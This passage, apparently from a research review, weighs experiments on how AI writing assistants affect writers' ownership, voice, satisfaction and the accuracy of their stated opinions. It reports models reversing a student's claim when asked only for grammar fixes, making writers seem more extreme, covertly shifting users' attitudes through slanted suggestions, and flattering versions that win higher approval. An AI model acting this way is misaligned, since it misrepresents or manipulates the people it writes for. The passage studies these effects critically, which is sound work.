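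The differences in satisfaction may not reflect the kind of help people received. Zhang and colleagues did not test these differences statistically, and each kind of help came with its own task, so people may have enjoyed writing a cover letter more than a business email. The pay scheme may also have affected satisfaction. Participants received $8, plus up to $10 more if their writing scored well, which gave them a reason to be pleased with polished text whoever had written it.

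Other research suggests that people accept this trade knowingly. Joshi and Vogel cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants felt less ownership when the AI was the main writer, yet were willing to give up part of their payment for its help. In terms of the earlier model, U = q − a, they noticed the loss, a, and still found the help worth having. Their choice of the AI would accurately record their overall preference, but not how much ownership they had given up.

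### Style, comments and highlights

Zhang and colleagues hoped that coaching would protect people's sense of ownership. People reported slightly more ownership with Emma than with the generic suggestions, but the difference was too small to attribute to the coaching, especially because the two involved different tasks.

Personalising the suggestions worked better. Half the participants submitted a sample of their writing. GPT-4o summarised its style in five points, and the editor added these to the instructions used to generate each suggestion. Zhang and colleagues report that this raised ownership by 0.43 points, but their average includes the email, which everyone wrote without suggestions. The difference between participants with and without personalisation was 0.10 points for the email, 0.34 for the proposal and 0.86 for the cover letter, and only the last was statistically reliable.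 Personalisation cut the loss of ownership on the cover letter from 1.23 points to 0.47.

A cover letter is about its writer, so it makes sense that a familiar style would matter more there than in a proposal for a software feature. Without personalisation, Emma tended to offer phrases that any applicant could have written, such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset". Because only one group contributed a writing sample, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of contributing one from the effect of a better match. But people with personalised suggestions used more AI text, by about five percentage points, and felt more ownership, which counts against the idea that ownership simply falls with every word the AI supplies.

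In experiments that Joshi and Vogel summarise, Lehmann and colleagues found that people felt more ownership when they inserted suggestions by hand than when the system inserted them automatically, and Dhillon and colleagues found that paragraph-long suggestions reduced ownership more than single-sentence ones did.

Lou and colleagues asked 22 students to revise essays in Microsoft Word with feedback from GPT-4o, which appeared either in a chat window or as comments attached to particular passages. For grammar and style, students pasted an average of 199 words at a time and changed 22.5% of the essay with the chat, compared with 35 words and 6.8% with the comments. One student said of the chat, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." Students felt more ownership and control with the comments, but also reported more effort.

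The essays were practice answers for an American college admissions test, written by other people. The students rated their ownership of a revision, so the experiment can't show whether comments protect a writer's attachment to her own text, but their editing behaviour is still useful evidence. For small corrections, the chat led students to change passages that didn't necessarily need it, and each change could alter the meaning. When they worked on an essay's structure, they changed similar proportions of it with both interfaces.

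*AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 46 people read two opposing articles on a topic such as social media or vaping and then write an argumentative essay with AI suggestions. For 24 of them, the AI personalised its suggestions by drawing only on the passages they had highlighted while reading. For the other 22, it drew on the full articles. The group with personalised suggestions reported less ownership, less autonomy and less personal credit for the essay, even though the suggestions came from their own selections. They also highlighted more, spent longer reading and edited less.

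Qin and colleagues think that people had started highlighting to give the AI input rather than to understand the articles. In the group whose highlights had no effect on the suggestions, people who highlighted actively tended to edit more and feel a stronger sense of ownership. This also qualifies the findings about effort, because the people with personalised suggestions did more work before they began to write, but it didn't make the essay feel more like theirs.

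This result may be compatible with *Who Owns the Text?*, because the two experiments personalised different things. Zhang and colleagues personalised the style of the suggestions, and the writer still decided, one sentence at a time, what her letter was about. Qin and colleagues personalised the material. Once a reader had marked the passages she found important, the AI could turn them into an argument, which is most of the work of writing an argumentative essay. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has yet varied style and material separately in the same experiment. The two experiments also differ in task, length of text and design.

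### Real letters and better models

Nearly everyone in these experiments wrote a text in a single session and would never use it. The cover letters went to an invented company for an applicant with an invented career. Participants in the email task still rated their ownership of a message from a fictional firm at 5.6 out of 7. People can evidently feel that a text is theirs because they composed it, even when they have no stake in what it says. The resident, by contrast, cares about her opinion of the bus lane. Because a real letter matters to her, the loss of ownership might feel worse, or she might correct the draft more carefully and lose less.

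The models were also much weaker than those people use in late 2026, and better models could either increase or decrease feelings of ownership. Joshi and Vogel point out that the plateau they found might disappear if a model followed a long prompt faithfully enough to keep the writer's details and wording. But better suggestions can also be harder to think of as one's own. Joshi and Vogel mention Metaphoria, an earlier tool that suggested metaphors to people writing poems. The poets felt less ownership when they used it, especially when the suggestions were very good.

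## When writers say their voice is gone, does their satisfaction fall?

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. As noted earlier, heavy users of a language model missed their own voice but were about as satisfied as other writers.

### The money essays

The participants were native English speakers living in the United States, and each received $8 for a task of about 35 minutes. Forty-five wrote without AI. The other 55 had a chat window with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Many chose not to let it write for them. Before running their analyses, Abdulhai and colleagues split the 55 into heavy users and an "LLM-influenced" group, based on the transcripts, the essays and each person's estimate of how much the model had contributed.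 The influenced group had ignored the model or used it for information and advice.

One heavy user gave the model a thesis, asked for the essay one paragraph at a time and put the paragraphs together. Another asked for an objective opening and a more subjective second paragraph, typed "Now reach a conclusion" and then asked for a one-line ending.

Afterwards, everyone rated statements such as "I was satisfied with the essay" and "I felt the essay was written in my voice", and said how creative they had been. Heavy users rated voice much lower than the control group did (t(69) = 5.80) and creativity somewhat lower (t(69) = 2.11). A t value is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference, and chance alone seldom produces one above 2. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, in how much they had struggled, or in how hard they found it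 to organise their thoughts. The influenced group answered much like the control group on every question.

The 69 in brackets means that the test compared 71 people. If they included the whole control group, about 26 were heavy users, and the difference between the groups was about 1.4 standard deviations for voice and 0.5 for creativity. The average heavy user would then have rated her essay's voice lower than roughly nine in ten people in the control group rated theirs.

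### Was satisfaction really equal?

A comparison of 45 people with 26 can easily miss a modest difference. Even if the two groups' average satisfaction had been identical, the data would be compatible with a true drop of up to about half a standard deviation. If using the model had reduced satisfaction as much as it reduced creativity, an experiment of this size would miss it nearly half the time, though it would almost certainly detect a drop as large as the one in voice. The safe conclusion is that satisfaction fell much less than voice did, if it fell at all.

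Selection is a harder problem. Access to the model was randomly assigned, but people chose how heavily to use it. Heavy users might be people who dislike their own writing. They would then have been less satisfied than average with an unaided essay, and their average score would hide a gain in satisfaction from using the model. If they were instead easily pleased, the same score would hide a loss.

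The influenced group offers a partial check. Because access was assigned at random, the 55 people with it should resemble the 45 without it. If the heavy users were unusually critical of their own writing, the rest of the 55 should have been unusually happy with theirs and scored above the control group, but they scored about the same. This counts against a large imbalance, provided that light use of the model had little effect on satisfaction, but about 29 people are too few to rule out a smaller one.

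A cleaner analysis would compare everyone who had access with everyone who didn't. This would roughly halve the difference in voice, because the influenced group resembled the control group. The difference in voice would probably still be statistically significant, but the difference in creativity probably would not.

The boundary between the groups was also a matter of judgement. One person in the influenced group asked for feedback on a draft and used some of the model's rewritten sentences almost word for word in the final essay.

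### More neutral essays

Essays by heavy users were also more likely to take no side. Abdulhai and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, classify each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative difference, so the shares could be 17% and 10%, for example, or 84% and 50%. If the test simply scored each essay as neutral or not, the test statistic implies shares of around 70% among heavy users and around 40% in the control group.

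They infer that the heavy users' essays failed to convey what their writers thought. This may be true of some of them, but the questions before the task covered attitudes to AI and writing habits, not opinions about money. Afterwards, people could comment on how well the essay reflected their views, but they did not rate this. The user who supplied a thesis had asked for a balanced one, that people need some money for basic needs but can't buy true happiness with it, and her neutral essay did what she wanted. The user who typed "Now reach a conclusion" is more likely to have lost an opinion, although she may not have had one before the task.

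### What happens when a model edits

The bus-lane resident had written her own draft and asked only for improvements, so she had more reason to expect the result to sound like her than someone who lets a chatbot write most of an essay. To study that situation, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars from a dataset collected in 2021, before chatbots were widespread. The original writers had revised their own drafts after receiving expert feedback. Three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) revised the same first drafts, so each writer's changes can be compared with a model's.

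The researchers compared the revisions using an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. They reduced each list to two numbers, plotted every draft as a point and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The arrows for human revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way. The examples suggest that this direction was towards support for self-driving cars. In one of them, a model removed the drawbacks that the writer had mentioned.

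How far the essays moved depended heavily on the instruction. Averaged over the essays, and without the expert feedback, the shifts on one of these maps were:

| Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| "Minimal" edit | 0.347 | 0.240 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios are meaningful. A request to revise for grammar moved essays about a ninth as far as a "minimal" edit with Gemini, and about a fifth as far with GPT-5-mini. The label "minimal" is misleading, because the instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," and a model that rewrote the essay was following it. The evidence that models ignore requests for light edits is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests, and rests mainly on the grammar results.

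An essay's meaning can change seriously even when its arrow is short. Changing "may" to "will" would barely move an essay on the map, and Abdulhai and colleagues give examples in which a model asked to correct grammar altered a claim. A long arrow also doesn't necessarily mean that the essay argues for a different position, because embeddings respond to style as well as content.

A second measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how often each word appears in two texts. It is 0 when the proportions are identical and rises as the texts share less vocabulary. The human writers kept most of their own words when revising, and their revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. The models replaced a large part of the writers' words. Claude's general revisions averaged 0.48, and all three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 when given the "minimal" instruction and the expert feedback.

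Many of the lost words were personal. Models cut pronouns by 40–60% in general revisions, whereas human writers changed the frequency of every word class by less than about 5%. "I" and "my" often disappear when a model turns a first-person anecdote into a general argument, which may be why writers say that a text no longer sounds like them. The editing study can't confirm this, because the essays' writers never saw the models' versions.

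Newer models have the same tendency. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal narratives, and measured 13 markers of style, including contractions and references to oneself. All three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. Asking them to preserve the writer's voice made the changes smaller but mostly did not alter their direction. A writer who asks a model to keep her voice will therefore lose less of it, but her writing will probably still become more like everyone else's.

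### Satisfaction in other experiments

Experiments that measured both satisfaction and some form of lost authorship had different results for satisfaction. With the editor Zhang and colleagues tested, ownership fell and satisfaction rose. In Qin and colleagues' highlighting experiment, personalised suggestions lowered ownership with no detectable change in satisfaction. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) found something similar with a broader rating. Students who had often let ChatGPT write the entire essay reported less ownership than three of the other groups, but the groups did not differ significantly in total score on the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire about how well a tool supports creative work. These students also chose how to use the model, so the same selection problem applies.

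*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), by contrast, found that people who received writing suggestions were less satisfied than those who wrote alone, by 2.14 points with sentence-length suggestions and 1.89 points with paragraph-length ones. Ownership also fell, even though the paragraph-length suggestions improved the quality of the text. The paper tentatively attributes this to effort justification, people's tendency to value a result more because they worked for it.

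Two papers give conflicting accounts of writers' satisfaction in the same dataset. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, researchers recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and the paper's discussion describes the unaided writers as more satisfied. A critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026), points out that the unaided writers were less satisfied than the other groups in the first session. Their ratings rose in later sessions but never reached those of the search-engine group.

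The tasks, models and interfaces differed too much to say why satisfaction rose in one experiment and fell in another. Satisfaction sometimes falls along with ownership, so an overall rating can sometimes reflect the loss. But satisfaction also stays level or rises often enough when ownership falls that a developer can't use it to check whether writers have lost ownership.

### Why satisfaction might hold up

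The project's summary calls the result a "paradox of preferences" and argues that optimising for preferences is not enough to preserve creativity and meaning. The study did not train a model, and agreeing with "I was satisfied with the essay" is not the same as choosing between two drafts. But the result shows how information about writers losing their voice could go missing before training starts. Whether it is a paradox depends on why satisfaction did not fall.

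Perhaps heavy users weighed the lost voice against something they gained. In U = q − a, the model raised both the quality of the text, q, and the loss of authorship, a, and the two increases roughly cancelled out. The most obvious other gain is saved effort, but heavy users did not report less struggle or find it easier to organise their thoughts. They may still have saved time, or thought the essay better than one they could have written. If so, their satisfaction accurately reflected both the gains and the loss, and there was no paradox. A developer would still want to know about the loss, because writers would have been more pleased with an equally polished draft that kept more of their voice. Researchers could test this explanation by recording writing time and asking people how good they think the essay is. Among people who gained equally in time and quality, those who lost more of their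 voice should be less satisfied.

The heavy users may also have noticed the loss and not minded it. Few people need an essay on money and happiness, written for $8, to sound like them. If so, people should complain more when the writing is more personal. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), in which people wrote letters or reflections about gratitude with AI help, provides a little evidence on this. One participant found the suggestions "more fake and inauthentic" and wanted the writing to be sincere and in their own words. Another declined to use the tool for anything "potentially meaningful". But only 8% of participants raised concerns of this kind, while 15% asked for better and less repetitive suggestions. The true share with such concerns may be higher than 8%, since people don't mention everything that bothers them in an open comment, but the result doesn't suggest that most people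 object, even when the subject is personal.

Having a reputation at stake may not change much either. Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large AI conference where senior colleagues can see who wrote each review. A detection tool classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated, although the conference forbade this. Evidently some people will let a model write for them even when their professional reputation is at stake, but nobody asked these reviewers whether they missed their own voice or were satisfied. A direct test would randomly assign people to write either a practice text or one they will use, such as a toast for a friend's wedding, and give both groups the same assistant. If voice matters only when people will use the text, losing it should reduce satisfaction with the toast but not with the practice text.

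The wording of the question may also explain the result. "I was satisfied with the essay" asks about a product, so a heavy user could agree because the essay was fluent and met the requirements. Questions about the writer herself may give different answers. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people whose argumentative essay was drafted mainly by ChatGPT took less pride in it than people who had written alone. Pride and satisfaction are both favourable overall judgements, but pride depends more on having done the work. An experiment could test this explanation by asking half the writers whether they are satisfied with the essay and the other half whether they are satisfied to have it represent them. If only the second rating falls, the usual question doesn't detect a loss of voice.

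Satisfaction can also depend on how the assistant behaves. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement scored about half a point lower on satisfaction, on a five-point scale, than the versions instructed to flatter. In separate tests, it was much better at sticking to correct answers under pressure. The resident might give a lower rating, for the same reason, to an assistant that asked whether she really wanted to drop the six-month trial. This is only an analogy, because the instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked its manner. Naveed and Fain also had 198 other people revise emails with feedback from the four versions. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality,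 and the researchers collected no satisfaction ratings, so this task can't show whether writers approve of the help that benefits them most.

These explanations are compatible, and different writers may fit different ones. Existing data from the money study could help test them, since everyone in it rated both voice and satisfaction. If the heavy users who missed their voice most were also the least satisfied, their satisfaction ratings reflected the loss and something else made up for it. If the two ratings were unrelated, either the heavy users didn't care about their voice or they didn't think the satisfaction question was asking about it. With about 26 people, only a fairly strong relationship would be detectable.

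## What do writers choose when they do not notice that the text has changed their message?

The heavy users in the money study noticed that their essays no longer sounded like them, but the bus-lane resident didn't notice that her message had changed, because she thought the new paragraph said what she meant. Röttger and colleagues studied her situation on a large scale, and part of their result challenges the view that ratings miss a loss. The writers rated the texts themselves and could choose their own, but in most cases they still chose the AI's.

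### Writers rate their own paragraphs

The main study took place in the summer of 2025. Its 1,501 writers were British adults, and each received three political propositions at random from a pool of 100, with as many left-wing as right-wing ones. One was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. For each proposition, the procedure was as follows:

1. The writer rated her agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
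2. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o received one of these three inputs and produced its own paragraph. If it had only the rating or the bullet points, its instructions were to write 100–150 words. If it had her paragraph, they were to "rewrite" or "improve" it without changing the length.
3. The writer edited the AI paragraph until she felt that it reflected her opinion.
4. She chose the paragraph she would rather use to explain her opinion to someone, or said that she liked them equally.

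Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were small. They preferred it outright in 2,835 of 4,503 cases (63.0%) and preferred their own in 15.7%. In 52.1% of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, or about a third of all cases, they gave as a reason that it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

### What readers thought of the writers

Another 10,017 people each read ten paragraphs and rated them on 29 attributes, from the clarity of the text to the writer's likely income. Nobody told them AI might be involved. On average, ten readers rated each paragraph. The main comparison includes the writers' edits and excludes cases where the writer preferred her own paragraph, since she presumably would not have sent the other one.

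AI assistance changed readers' impressions on all 29 attributes. Writers seemed more confident, by 7.8 points out of 100, as well as more optimistic and less angry. Readers also took them to be better educated and richer. Röttger and colleagues had separately asked the writers how acceptable they would find each of these changes, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 meant ambivalent. For four of the attributes, the results were:

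| With AI, readers found the text or writer | Change in readers' ratings (points) | Writers' acceptance of such a change (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers welcomed the first three changes and generally disliked the fourth. When the researchers later trained reward models to reduce the effect on extremity, they weighted errors by how many writers objected to them. Judging by these weights, about 69% of writers objected to seeming more extreme and about 45% to seeming more moderate.

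A shift of 4.5 points is small for any one writer, and it is an average over all kinds of input. Across the 20 attributes that readers rated from 0 to 100, impressions moved by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating, 10.2 when it had the writer's bullet points, 6.0 when it improved the writer's paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote the paragraph. The resident submitted a full draft, so readers' impression of her probably changed less than if she had typed a line or two.

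AI raised apparent confidence most for tentative writers. Those who seemed unusually unsure in their own paragraphs (at the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points, while those who already seemed very sure (at the 90th) gained 2.6. A hesitant writer may have a firm opinion but be bad at expressing it, in which case the AI has helped her. But she may also have hesitated because she was unsure, in which case the AI has hidden her uncertainty from readers.

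### The case that nothing was lost

This experiment applied most of the remedies for a comparison that leaves out the writer's loss. The writer judged the texts herself, and her own paragraph was one of the options. The question was about explaining her opinion, which is more specific than asking which text is "better". She had already written her paragraph, so choosing the other one saved her no work. If she still says the AI paragraph reflects her opinion better, it seems presumptuous to tell her she is wrong. People sometimes recognise in somebody else's sentence a thought they had tried and failed to put into words.

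Her choice may also serve her purposes. In a later study, Röttger and colleagues gave 802 new readers 20p per paragraph and let them entrust any part of it to the paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers entrusted 1.56p more to AI-assisted writers. In another study, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive. Both advantages were largest where the AI had most changed readers' impressions, but this doesn't show that the changes caused them, because large changes were more common where the writer's own paragraph was weak. Whatever the cause, someone who wants to win over the readers of a local paper has a reason to choose the AI version.

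Study 2 tested whether writers would choose differently if they knew what AI does to their opinions. It used the same procedure with 669 new writers, some of whom saw a pop-up message before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose. One version warned them about the two effects that writers liked least, seeming more extreme and seeming less open to changing their minds. A second mentioned the two they liked most, greater clarity and relevance, and a third mentioned all four. Writers who saw no message edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them outright, and none of the messages reliably changed either figure. With roughly 500 choices in each group, the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but a warning that writers took seriously should have had a larger effect.

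Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the possible effects is unlikely to explain writers' choices. They consider the alternative that writers know AI distorts their opinions and accept this in return for better prose. In the earlier model, U = q − a, a writer might object to seeming 4.5 points more extreme if nothing else changed, but accept it if her text also became 23.4 points more informative. Her choice would then take the loss into account.

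Readers inferred views that most writers said they didn't want to convey, but no writer found out how readers had understood her. The warning was only that AI "tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". To apply it, a writer had to judge whether her paragraph had that problem. She already knew what she thought, so she may have read her own opinion into the text. She could therefore believe the warning and still think her paragraph was fine. Study 2 is good evidence that writers don't change their choices when they learn of a general risk. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if they learned that readers had placed them at 78 when they had placed themselves at 62.

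The trade-off also fits poorly with the reason many writers gave, which was that the paragraph reflects their opinion better. Someone who knowingly accepts a distorted opinion for the sake of clear prose has no reason to say this. It is a claim about the text that other people can check.

### Who decides whether a paragraph is accurate?

One view is that the writer is the final judge of whether a paragraph expresses her opinion. Only she knows that opinion, and if she has read, edited and approved the paragraph, a stranger who finds it extreme may have misread it. Readers in this experiment guessed people's incomes from a paragraph about policy, so they were evidently willing to infer far more than was written. Good prose may also make a moderate view sound extreme. Readers' ratings of extremity correlated with their ratings of the writer's confidence (r = 0.60) and of clarity (r = 0.52).

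On the opposite view, readers decide, because the paragraph is meant to inform them. When the resident reads the new version, she can supply the missing six-month trial from memory, but the shopkeeper can't, because he has only the printed text.

Accuracy depends on both what the writer thinks and what readers understand, so neither her approval nor their impressions can establish it alone. Her approval is only her estimate of how well the two match. To measure the match, a researcher has to record the writer's opinion before she sees any AI text, then ask readers to estimate that opinion.

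A text can make someone seem more extreme and still represent her more accurately. Suppose the resident rates her support for the bus lane at 60 out of 100. Her own draft is muddled, and readers guess 52, close to the neutral midpoint. If readers of the AI version guess 63, she seems more extreme, but their guess is closer to her own rating. If readers instead guess 58 from her draft and 75 from the AI version, the AI version has misrepresented her. The increase in extremity that Röttger and colleagues found is consistent with both cases.

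They did compare readers' impressions with writers' answers to the same questions, such as how confident the writer was. AI assistance made readers less accurate. This is the most important result for deciding between the two explanations, though they report it in a single sentence and leave the details to a supplement. It counts against the idea that the AI merely brought out what writers had failed to express. The result is an average, so many writers may have been right to approve their paragraphs. The comparison is also imprecise, because a writer and a reader may mean different things by a 60, and the writer's opinion may have become firmer as she wrote. Still, a writer's approval is weaker evidence than it seems that her paragraph conveys her views accurately.

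### Vows, apologies and the measurement of style

A writer can also misjudge her own voice. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined whether people can edit an AI draft until it sounds like them. Most of the analysis covers 81 participants, who each picked six of eight kinds of personal text, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote two alone. For the other four, they supplied details such as where a couple met, OpenAI's o4-mini turned these into a draft of about 150 words, and they edited the draft to reflect their personal style. They then rated how well each text captured that style.

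To measure style independently, Baumler and colleagues used an embedding called LUAR. Its developers trained it on authorship, unlike the embedding that mapped the self-driving essays. Training moves the lists of numbers for two texts closer together if the same person wrote both, and further apart if different people did. The lists should therefore reflect habits that a person carries from one text to the next, such as punctuation and favourite constructions, more than the topic. The researchers compared texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

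Editing moved the drafts towards each participant's own style (g = 0.55) and away from that of AI text (g = −0.41), where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. But the edited texts were still much closer to AI text than to what the same people had written alone (g = −1.43). The participants did not perceive this gap, and judged their edited texts to be as representative of their style as their unaided ones (g = 0.01).

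One participant gave an apology letter British spellings and added that they had caused "a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" The edited letter was clearly closer to that participant's style than the draft, as measured by the embedding. Another participant edited a set of wedding vows by changing "My love" to "My soon to be husband" and altering a few other phrases, but kept about nine in ten words. By the same measure, the edited vows were no closer to that participant's style than the draft.

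The embedding is an imperfect measure of personal style. Baumler and colleagues tested it by comparing one unaided text with 81 others, one of which was by the same person. It ranked the right author first 45% of the time, far above the roughly 1% expected from guessing but still less than half. Each person's style was also represented by only two unaided texts, written for different occasions from the edited ones. Someone may write a condolence letter and a wedding vow quite differently, which would make the edited texts look less like her than they are. A second embedding showed an even larger gap (g = −2.30), but it relied on the same two texts.

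AI drafts also resemble one another far more than people's texts do, so an edited text that keeps a few stock phrases may be close to all of them. The gap of 1.43 would be easier to interpret if we knew how closely two unaided texts by the same person resemble each other. An embedding also weights whatever distinguishes authors statistically, including habits that a writer may not consider part of her voice. Participants' ratings correlated only weakly with the embedding's measurements (r = 0.24).

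Friends or relatives would be better judges, since they know how the writer sounds, but the study had none. Its safest finding is that traces of AI style survived the editing and that writers either didn't notice them or didn't mind. In the money study, by contrast, people who relied heavily on a model said clearly that the essay wasn't in their voice. Editing may restore the feeling of authorship more fully than it restores the style, much as moving a pointless slider made people feel closer to a story. Excluding people who never edited any of their drafts from the analysis may also have contributed to the difference.

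These writers would still have favoured the AI-drafted texts in their ratings. Asked how they would like to write in future when personal style matters, 58 of the 81 chose to edit an AI draft, 20 to write alone and three to use an AI draft unchanged.

### Assistants with an opinion

In the studies so far, the AI received the writer's own opinion or details. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) instead chose the opinion the AI would promote. They had 1,506 Americans write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers gave instructions the writers could not see, to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused, and she could accept it word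 by word or keep typing.

Judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The effect was largest among people who rushed, but it was still substantial among those who spent four to six minutes on the post.

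Most writers did not think the assistant had changed their argument. When it shared their likely opinion, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% when it opposed that opinion.

To investigate how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, gave 19 people a similar task and then interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. Many had begun with their own thoughts, but once a suggestion appeared, they stopped composing and started checking whether they agreed with it. If they did, they often kept it. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another recognised that they had drifted from a neutral position and was "fine with it". People felt in control throughout because they could always have changed the text.

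Much more text will pass the test "Do I disagree with this?" than the test "Is this what I would have said?" The resident might agree that passengers would gain from the bus lane and that any disruption would be short, even though her own main points were the trial and the shops. Participants in *Reactive Writers* accepted short suggestions as they typed, so their interviews can't establish what happened when Röttger and colleagues asked people to edit a finished paragraph until it reflected their opinion. But if the people editing those paragraphs also checked only for disagreement, that would explain why they edited so little and still felt that the paragraph was theirs.

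The influence also appeared in a survey shortly after the writing task, in which 45% of people whose assistant had praised social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The standardised effects were small (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one). Jakesch and colleagues had not asked for people's opinions beforehand, so they could compare groups but couldn't measure how each person's opinion changed.

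A follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, filled that gap. According to Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the second of the study's two experiments recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people with a slanted assistant shifted towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not change.

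The first experiment, with 1,485 people, was about standardised tests in schools. Attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and they shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the slant before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither disclosure reduced the shift. Together with Study 2, this makes general warnings look like a poor safeguard. Both experiments measured only short-term changes, and Dolan notes that nobody yet knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or months.

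These assistants were deliberately one-sided, unlike most commercial ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use. The results still matter for how researchers measure accuracy. If a slanted assistant changes both the text and the writer's opinion, she may sincerely report in a survey afterwards that the text expresses her view, because her view has changed too. Comparing the text with the opinion she held before writing would reveal the change, but not whether she was manipulated or persuaded by a good argument.

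### More neutral or more extreme?

In the money study, heavy users of AI wrote more neutral essays, whereas AI made the British writers seem more extreme. The two results look contradictory, but the tasks had little in common:

| | Money essays | Political paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does money lead to happiness? | Do you agree with this policy? |
| What the model knew of the writer's opinion | Whatever she chose to tell it | Her rating, her reasons or her full paragraph |
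| Who used AI text | People who chose to rely on it | Everyone received an AI paragraph |
| Who judged the result | GPT-4o, with three categories | About ten readers per paragraph, on a scale |
| Result | More essays took no side | Writers seemed further from neutral |

The most important difference is probably whether the model was given the writer's opinion. A model given an open question and no opinion has little basis for taking a side, and an essay that weighs both is a safe answer. The heavy user who typed "Now reach a conclusion" left the conclusion to the model. The British writers' models always had a position to work from. A model told that a writer supports a policy at 65 out of 100 can easily write her a paragraph that argues for the policy and leaves out the doubts that kept her from 90. The effect on extremity was strongest when the model worked from bullet points, which gave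 it the writer's reasons but probably few of her hedges.

The questions also suit different kinds of answer. "Up to a point" is a sensible reply to whether money leads to happiness, and it counts as neutral. A proposal for compulsory vaccination tends to get a yes or no. Selection may play a part too, because those who let the model write may have been people without a strong opinion about money.

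A model given the writer's opinion may still fail to preserve it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes a student who wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh their drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. A Claude model asked to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is nearly the opposite. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but deleted "perhaps". The edit made the conclusion firmer but moved the reasoning towards the other side, so a single score for extremity would describe the change poorly.

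No experiment has yet tested this explanation in isolation. A direct test would give the same people the same question and vary only whether the model receives their opinion before it writes. If the explanation is right, the model could make the resident's view seem either weaker or stronger than it is. If she asked for "a paragraph about the bus lane", she might get an even-handed summary that hides her support, and if she submitted her cautious draft, she might get a campaign leaflet. Readers of either version wouldn't learn that she wants to try the lane for six months and see how the shops do.

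## What do ratings from deployed assistants show?

Unlike most participants in these experiments, people who ask a deployed assistant for a message to an ex-partner may well send it, and some rate the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than half a million Claude conversations with such ratings. Approval was higher than average in conversations that put the user's own judgement at risk, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's words and later regretted it.

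### Half a million ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period and rated ones for longer. Sharma and colleagues sampled 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, taking about the same number from each full month. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up.

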